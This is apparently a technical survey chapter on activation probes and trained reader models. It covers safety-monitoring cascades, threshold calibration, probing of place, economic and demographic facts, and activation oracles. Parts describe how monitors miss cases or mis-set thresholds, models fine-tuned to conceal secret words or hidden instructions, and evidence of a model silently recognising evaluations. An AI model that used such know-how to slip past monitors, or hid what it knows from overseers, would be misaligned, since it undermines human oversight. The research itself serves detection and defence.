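In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens all the traffic, and a model that uses more compute reviews a selection. If the detector in the example passes its 10,089 alarms to a reviewer that keeps 90 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct, and the reviewer has processed only about 1 percent of the traffic. The reviewer can't recover the ten cases that the detector missed, and more false alarms will remain if the detector and reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

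McKenzie and colleagues sent a language model the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This worked better than either method alone across a range of budgets. But half of their test texts were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with 100 true cases per million, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, and the same rule would send the language model the wrong conversations. A live system therefore needs to select conversations using thresholds on the probe score itself.

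Anthropic uses a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built one from two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and passed on roughly 10 percent of exchanges. It accounted for 77 percent of the total compute because it read every exchange. In the final system, a linear probe screens the exchanges, and the second stage combines a probe's score with a language model's.

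The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-model cascade and less than a fortieth as much as one language model checking every exchange. The eightfold saving is a better measure of what probes contribute, because the larger one also reflects newer models and other engineering improvements. The updated second-stage model alone cut compute by a factor of three.

The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. They also gave high-scoring tokens the most weight in training, so the probe can rate the opening of an exchange as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful.

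Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38 percent for its predecessor. The paper treats the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries. At that rate, a million harmless queries would produce 500 refusals. The paper also reports that the system adds about 1 percent to computation.

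A cascade can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many harmless prompts, such as a question about how a past breach happened, look similar. The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2.

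Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, then tested on requests surrounded by whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the last column below, the same weights are applied to all the test sets, short and long.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
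| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes a short request. An attention probe can fail in the same way. Suppose it gives each of ten harmful tokens 20,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The ten tokens have 99.5 percent of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 18 percent in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues' results show the attention probe raising too few alarms on long prompts, although they describe the problem as too many.

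The MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own scoring direction, and adds up the highest token score from each head. This avoids dilution but produces more false alarms on long prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe uses the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to search for better programs, found a design with a similar overall error. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times more expensive.

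The rolling-window probe fixed the length problem but still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Flash. The probe raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 per million, so it too is better suited to screening than to blocking.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Flash decides the cases in between. Sending Flash 8 percent of the prompts gave a lower error than using either detector alone, and a cascade could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These estimates are very uncertain, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs on Gemini.

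### Long agent sessions

In an agent session, a model works through many steps with tools, and the harmful part may be one request or one command. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which the company Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers and revises it at every token:

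$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for its new content, $z_t$ sets how much of each entry to replace, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The probe computes $\tilde h_t$ and $z_t$ from the current activation. Because the memory carries over from token to token, an early request can affect scores much later, and the work per token stays constant as the session grows.

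A language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. The training set had more than a million labelled chunks. The researchers set thresholds that flagged at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7 percent.

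Most of that lead comes from locating the harm within a session. The two were closer on whole sessions, where the probe detected 94.1 percent of harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6 percent. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8 percent against 7.2 percent, and it had the advantage of training on labels from the same process that labelled the test data. At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1 percent of harmless sessions, the gap on whole sessions was wider, with the probe detecting 80.2 percent of harmful ones and Kimi K3 detecting 64.9 percent.

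Similar probes trained with one label per session, instead of one per chunk, were slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful chunks. With chunk labels, the first alert came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66 percent of harmful sessions and after it in 28 percent. The remaining 6 percent had no alert.

The false-alarm rate also depended on the source of the sessions. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 6.9 percent of harmless sessions from deployment data but 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent of those coding sessions, although it scored whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously.

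### From scores to alarms

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited how probe scores are turned into alarms in four settings. An operator first has to decide what counts as one alarm. If a probe scores an agent ten times during a task, with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. This per-task rate is the one that matters when a person reviews whole tasks.

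The operator then sets a threshold using harmless cases kept out of training. The most cautious choice is the highest of their $m$ scores. This threshold is too low for a 5 percent limit if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the level that 5 percent of harmless cases exceed, which has probability $0.95^m$. Keeping that risk under 5 percent requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

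or at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of Gao's settings, a set of browser tasks, had only 23, too few to certify even a 10 percent limit. By the same formula, certifying a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, roughly what the example of a million conversations calls for, takes about 30,000 harmless cases.

On the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64 percent of true cases with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from how cautiously the threshold was set. With only 69 harmless cases available, it had to be set at their highest score, and the false-alarm rate on the test data was 0.7 percent.

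The results were worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools return text containing planted instructions. Gao used probes to predict whether the agent would follow them, and counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but with its threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Thresholds intended for 10 percent false alarms produced 18.7 to 20 percent on the test data. Gao calculates that chance would produce a rate of 18.7 percent or higher about once in 570 trials, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

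Updating the model can also invalidate a threshold, because the new version's activations may differ. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether an unchanged probe stays reliable after a routine update.

### Running probes on a server

Software for serving models, such as vLLM, processes many users' requests together. Each layer outputs one table whose rows belong to different requests, and the arrangement changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that matches each row to its request and token before passing it to a probe. The software also has to collect the right vector. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns the MLP's output separately from the rest of the residual stream, so a program that saved only the MLP's output would give the probe the wrong input without causing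 an error.

An inline probe runs before the model generates the next token, so it can stop a reply. The operator can choose in advance whether the reply continues or ends if the probe takes too long. In vLLM, waiting for one probe delays every request in the batch, and a stopped request usually produces at least one more token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, but by default it skips some activations if it falls behind.

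Alfano and colleagues measured how much the probe slowed a server with four graphics processors (GPUs) and 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared those GPUs, total output fell by 4.8 percent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU just for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6 percent, but output per GPU fell by about 20 percent.

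## Facts about places, firms and users that the prompt does not state

When a probe estimates a fact that the prompt does not state, such as a city's latitude, the information must come from what the model learned in training or from clues in the wording. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

### Places and dates

Earlier researchers had recovered rough locations from word statistics, but only for a few hundred well-known cities. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge probes to predict coordinates or dates from Llama-2's activations on names alone, with six datasets of about 20,000 to 40,000 names each. Adding a question about the coordinates or date to the prompt made little difference, so the models seem to compute this information whenever they read a name.

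To test how much of the result could come from spelling, Garg later fitted a predictor to counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, using the same training and test names. The $R^2$ values were as follows.

| Dataset | Spelling alone | Probe, Llama-2-7B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
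| Historical figures, year of death | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Spelling is informative partly because some names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", include their location. Even so, the probes for places worldwide account for 70 to 77 percent of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. The probes for New York City do no better than spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best there and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of cities. But a larger model may just use the boroughs and numbers in many of the names better.

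### Maps and word associations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a stronger baseline built from static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and also used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. The table gives results for 5,984 places not used to train the probes.

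| Input to the probe | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, and notes that the article vectors match Pythia. They match it on $R^2$, but their median error is twice as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so placing a few locations on the wrong continent can offset many precise estimates. The article vectors also have an advantage because they start with the correct place, while a language model has to identify it from the name.

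Barenholtz also argues that the language models' advantage comes mostly from getting the country right. Guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 or more, higher than any of the probes achieved. Within countries, Llama-2's estimates correlated only 0.36 with true latitude and 0.24 with true longitude.

Some of that weakness probably comes from the probe. Nearly all the variation in the data is between countries, so fitting differences within countries barely improves the probe's overall score. When Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama-2's activations and fitted a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for US places also reached an $R^2$ of 0.80 with the same model, although it may have relied partly on recognising states.

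The results for dates are less favourable to the language models. The median error for a historical figure's year of death was 84 years with Llama-2-7B and 109 years with the article vectors. Neither could meaningfully order people who died in the same century.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested probes by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose estimated locations were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. With the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country raised this share from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random estimates. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position.

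Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, and every method then did worse than guessing the average location. This test is very demanding for a linear probe because, without the Americas, for example, the training data contain almost no places at the longitudes the probe has to predict. Longitude also wraps around, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out, so neighbouring islands on opposite sides of the 180-degree line have target values almost 360 degrees apart. The failure shows that these probes need labels from the region they are applied to, but a probe could fail this test even if the model had a map of the world.

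A model could learn a rough map just from which words occur together, so a map and word associations may not be competing explanations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that word vectors trained on such statistics form a curved sheet resembling a map, and finds similar shapes in large language models.

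### Economic statistics

Buckmann and colleagues tested whether probes could estimate statistics that appear in far fewer texts than a city's location does, such as the share of mortgages in arrears in a particular county. They covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 listed US firms, and regions of Britain, Germany and the European Union. Their main prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They ran it through Llama 3 8B, took the last token's activation at layer 25 of 32, and fitted a ridge regression to its 4,096 entries. For the counties, they tested the probe only on states that were absent from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising state averages.

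For population and other common statistics, the numbers the model wrote were at least as good as the probe's estimates, and for many large counties the model wrote the exact population. The probe did much better on less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Across the county and firm statistics, the probe's Spearman correlation was on average 16 percentage points higher than that of the written answers, for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

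The written answers tended to repeat a few values, and these ties lower a Spearman correlation. The ties are probably not the main reason for the gap, because the researchers reached the same conclusions with Pearson correlation, which uses the actual values instead of ranks.

Letting a model reason before answering didn't close the gap between written answers and probes. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from, on 500 counties or firms per statistic. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ generated reasoning that included a national average and the possible lingering effect of a 2012 hurricane. Its written answers were much better than Qwen 2.5's on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 had done worst, but not consistently better overall. A probe on Qwen 2.5's activations beat both models'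 written answers on most statistics. QwQ generated a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5.

With only 50 labelled examples, the probe beat the model's written answers on nearly every statistic. Estimating a statistic without any true values for it was harder. A small neural network trained only on the other statistics in a dataset usually did worse than the written answers. When the researchers added the model's written answers for the missing statistic to the training data as if they were true values, the network beat the written answers almost every time, by 7.2 percentage points on average.

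Activations can also help fill gaps in a dataset. Buckmann and colleagues deleted 10 to 50 percent of the values of up to five variables, then used standard methods to estimate them from the remaining values. Adding 25 numbers that summarise each place's or firm's activations reduced the average error by 14 percent on the county data. Probes trained on whole states or larger regions also estimated most statistics for the smaller areas within them more accurately than the written answers did. Population was an exception, and the Llama-based estimates of it were worse than random.

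### Do models "know more than they say"?

The title of the Bank of England paper claims that language models "know more than they say". This goes further than the finding that a probe can estimate a statistic more accurately than the model's written answer does, because the probe has learned from true values of the statistic. Suppose the activations encode each county's median income, and the share of overdue mortgages is 5 percent minus 0.05 points for every thousand dollars of income. A probe trained on a few dozen labelled counties could learn to estimate 2 percent for a county with an income of $60,000 and 1 percent for one with $80,000. The model might have information about incomes without ever having used it to estimate overdue mortgages.

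For firms, the probe may be using general traits such as size and industry, and learning from the labels how they relate to each statistic. A prompt with only the firm's name worked as well for most statistics as one that also named the statistic. If the model worked out a firm's total assets only when the prompt mentioned them, the name alone should have done worse. For regions, naming the statistic did improve the estimates, so the activation there probably contains information more specific to that statistic.

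Buckmann and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of cities by Li and colleagues that makes the gap look smaller. Li and colleagues asked a language model which features would help to predict a statistic, then had it write down values for those features. A separate predictor trained on these values did about as well as a linear probe on the activations. The model in that study could therefore state much of the useful information, but combining it required a predictor trained on true values of the statistic.

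The network trained on written answers is better evidence for the claim in the title, because it saw no true values of the statistic it was estimating. But it may have improved on the written answers by averaging out their errors. If a model writes 1, 3, 2 and 2 percent for four similar counties where the true share is about 2 percent, a network that gives similar estimates for similar activations will return about 2 percent for all four. The network was also trained on true values of the other statistics, which may have helped. The experiments show that activations contain information that can be used to improve on individual written answers, but not that the model had already formed a better estimate than the one it wrote.

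### The user's age, gender, education and status

Users rarely state their age or income, but a model could infer them from other details. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat-13B. They couldn't find suitable conversations with labelled users, so they generated 13,900 by instructing GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write conversations that reflected a given attribute of an imaginary user, such as being male.

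The researchers read an attribute by adding the start of a sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applying a logistic probe to its last token. Accuracy was very high and generally increased in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. Garg tested this with a classifier that used only word and character counts.

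| Attribute | Probe | Word and character counts | Always guessing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% |

The probes do no better than a classifier with no access to a language model. The models that wrote the conversations were told to make each attribute show in the text, so this result doesn't prove that the probed model has no representation of its user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, so some of the clues came from GPT-3.5's style.

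Chen and colleagues also tested the probes on 19 people, who chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78 percent of the time on average. But all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Always guessing "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right 82 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the ages of the two oldest participants. Choosing those guesses requires knowing who took part, but 78 percent is still weak evidence that the probes work on real users.

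### Stereotypes and real conversations

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on short introductions that either stated a user attribute or gave no information about it. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user asked about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits that people associate with a particular group.

For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified 98.8 percent of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4 percent of users with neutral interests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. The introductions used to train the probes didn't mention these interests, so the probes couldn't have learned the associations from their labels. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the Llama probe predicted the wrong gender in up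 to 38.6 percent of cases.

When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Less direct requests sometimes drew a stereotyped answer. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, the user asked for a story about a festival from their culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. However, the size of the shifts is uncertain because some of the probes made errors even in neutral conversations. Gemma's estimates became more random over time, and both Gemma's and Llama's tended towards "child" for age.

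The signal is much weaker in ordinary conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used more than 34,000 conversations between real people and chatbots, labelled with attributes the people reported themselves. The researchers fitted probes to Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and never split one person's conversations between training and test data, so the probes couldn't rely on recognising individuals. Most probes beat guessing in some of the later layers, but the best F1 scores were only about 0.40 for choosing among all groups and about 0.70 for balanced pairs. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

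The difference from Chen and colleagues' results probably comes more from the conversations than from the models. Nobody instructs a real person asking for a recipe to make their age or education obvious. An accuracy of 98 percent on role-played users is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot could profile its actual users from one conversation, although longer histories might reveal more.

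### Privacy and fairness

Seven of the 19 people who used the dashboard worried about privacy, and some of them mentioned targeted advertising. Five were uncomfortable seeing the model's inferences about them. But one participant said that if the inferences existed, it was better to see and adjust them than to leave them invisible. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether that inference affects its answers.

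A dashboard that is wrong about the user can still be useful if it accurately shows how the model represents that user. One man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed his gender as female. The estimates' accuracy over all turns was 58.6 percent for women and 70.4 percent for men, but with only 11 women and 8 men, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The dashboard also let people change the estimates by steering the model, and doing so exposed some unequal treatment. When Chen and colleagues set a user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered them before. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

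An attribute that a probe can read doesn't always affect the model's answers. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B classified the name at the end of a message as male or female with up to 72 percent accuracy, but the name had no effect on the model's outputs. The style of the message was much easier to decode and did affect them. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for an internal signal that tracks how far the answers shift in response to demographic cues, and reports that removing it suppresses the shift.

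A model can also give groups different advice without inferring anything about their members. In their study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions on several subjects, including what salary to ask for. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the largest gap between their average recommended salaries averaged about $360, while individual conversations could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the recommendation. Discussing a job search lowered the recommended salary, and younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower figures. Removing a representation of age from the model would not necessarily remove this difference. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics worked only for political questions.

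## Models trained to answer questions about activations

A probe trained to estimate a user's age can't estimate the user's occupation, so each new property needs its own labels and probe. The alternative is to train a second language model (the reader model) to take activations from the model being studied (the subject model) and answer questions about them in words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this task and a training method for it.

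Earlier methods, such as Patchscopes, insert an activation into a model that has not been trained for this task and have the model describe it. Pan and colleagues train the reader model on conversations in which the subject model follows a known instruction, for example to act like a pirate. The reader model receives activations from the conversation and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Barez and colleagues explain that another language model writes the instructions and the question-answer pairs. Some examples use activations from the user's message alone, so the reader model has to detect an instruction from its effect on later tokens.

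### How to train an activation oracle

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to a wider range of questions. Its reader model, the oracle, starts as a copy of the subject model, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

The subject model first processes a text, and the researchers save its activations for one or more tokens at 25, 50 or 75 percent of its depth. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation to the residual stream at its placeholder:

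$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the subject model's activation. If $h_i$ has length 5 and $v_i$ has length 200, the formula shrinks $v_i$ to length 5 before adding it. One oracle can therefore take activations from layers where their lengths differ greatly, although it loses any information in those lengths. The oracle's remaining layers process the result like any other prompt, and training makes the correct answer more likely.

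The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, on seven datasets that cover sentiment, verb tense, true and false statements, and similar properties |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answers to the open questions from Pan and colleagues |

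Text prediction needs no labels, so it can use any text. For two thirds of the classification examples, the oracle receives a single activation from near the end of the text. With activations from every token, it could often recover the text and classify that instead. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is far more computation than fitting a probe takes, but little by the standards of language model training.

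Karvonen and colleagues kept seven other classification datasets out of training, including ones for news topics and language identification. They also trained the oracles only on activations from the original subject models. In the harder tests, the activations came from copies of those models that had learned new facts through further training, and the prompts didn't contain those facts.

### Results on new questions

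In one of these tests, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers demanded the word from each model, collected activations while it processed the demand, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Other Gemma models had learned to treat every user as male, or every user as female, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle named the gender correctly 97 percent of the time. In a third test, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered 59 percent of them, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. Methods that only prompt the subject model did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

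On the held-out classification datasets, the oracles did clearly better than untrained models, which were close to chance. That comparison doesn't include probes, and the oracles haven't done better than probes where researchers have compared the two. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, gave oracles extra training on specific tasks about chains of reasoning, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether an oracle could tell when Qwen3-32B had changed its answer to match a user's stated preference. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 and a linear probe 0.77. The probe's score is probably too high, because they computed it on the probe's training data. With ten prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.13, so this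 result is weak evidence of how far apart the two methods are.

Accuracy can understate an oracle's ability to tell cases apart. On another test of this kind, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, but their score for "Yes" relative to "No" still tends to be higher when "Yes" is correct.

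A probe has the advantage of being trained on labels for the exact property in question, which an oracle's training may not have covered. Oracles are therefore most useful for questions without labelled data, such as why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, but their answers to such questions are unreliable. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about chains of reasoning, and a language model judged 49 percent of the answers vague or generic. Sampling several answers helps identify the reliable ones. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent by keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed, but only 19 percent of cases met that threshold.

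### Answers based on a short list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activations produced it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by restricting what the reader model receives. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the 16 highest scores. A decoder, a modified copy of the subject model, answers the question from those scores. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to find concepts that are useful for many questions.

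Huang and colleagues trained an encoder that resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict text instead of rebuilding the activation. They cut web passages into three parts of 16 tokens each. The encoder read activations from the middle part, and the decoder predicted the last part. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama 3.1 8B assumes about its user. These questions covered 78 attributes, such as employment, but not age or gender.

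The decoder did about as well on age and gender as a LatentQA reader model that received the full activations, so the restriction reduced performance only slightly on these questions. It reduced performance more when prompts used tricks to obtain harmful instructions. For one of three such tricks, removing the restriction more than tripled how often the decoder recognised what the subject model was about to do.

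The list of concepts also allows a partial check on surprising answers. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, its replies usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues consider this independent evidence because a separate procedure produced the descriptions. But it is weak evidence about why Llama refused, because the same description covers full stops and references to future events, and a request for bomb-making instructions raises legal issues whatever the reason for refusing. Comparing the concept's activity on harmful and harmless requests would help.

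A second case has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of such comparisons. Earlier researchers had corrected these errors by suppressing date-related neurons.

### Descriptions without a question

A researcher has to think of a question before putting it to an oracle, and the question may suggest an answer. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

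$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

Both models begin as copies of the subject model and first train on summaries of texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow the activations to be reconstructed accurately. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80% by the end of reinforcement learning.

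The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, as are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a long conversation isn't practical.

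Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests as tests. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the resulting descriptions referred to being evaluated. More than 5 percent of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being evaluated in its own text. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 percent) also met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

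### Did the reader model just reconstruct the prompt?

Suppose a user mentions a ward and a night shift, and an oracle answers that the user is a nurse. The subject model may have inferred this. But the oracle is also a capable language model, so it may have recovered the words "ward" and "night shift" from the activations and inferred the rest itself. Its answer would then show what someone could infer from the text, which may differ from what the subject model inferred. Researchers call this text inversion. It is a particular concern for oracles because they are trained mostly to predict nearby text.

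Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that earlier tests couldn't rule out that a reader model recovers the prompt from the activations and then answers from its own knowledge. The tests asked, for example, which currency a country uses, with the country named in the prompt. A reader model trained on the LatentQA data answered 64 percent of the questions correctly from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and an ordinary Llama given the prompt as text did equally well. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from activations. An ordinary Llama given the reconstructed prompts also averaged 64 percent.

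They next tested facts that no text-only model could infer. They invented people and their attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained the subject model on biographies of these people. The prompts didn't contain the attributes. The table gives the LatentQA reader model's accuracy, averaged over six attributes.

| Subject model learned the facts | Reader model learned the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
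| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% |
| No | Yes | 27% |

The reader model did just as well with activations from a subject model that had never learned the facts, so its correct answers must have come from its own training.

The scores are less conclusive about whether reader models can ever extract such facts. In the two conditions where the reader model had learned the facts, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so random guessing would be right at least 10 percent of the time. A logistic probe on the trained subject model's activations averaged only 25 percent, which suggests that the activations contained little information about the facts. The score of zero comes from a version with more possible answers, many of them made-up words that the reader model had never encountered.

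A fairer version gives the invented people real foods and sports in shuffled order. The LatentQA reader model was right at most 8 percent of the time on any attribute. Its answers matched the stereotypes that go with each name better than they matched the facts the subject model had learned.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated this test with their more broadly trained oracles. The open models averaged about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Text inversion can't explain these gains, because the prompt contained only a name. It also can't explain the secret-word results, because the word wasn't in the prompt or in anything the oracle had learned about that model.

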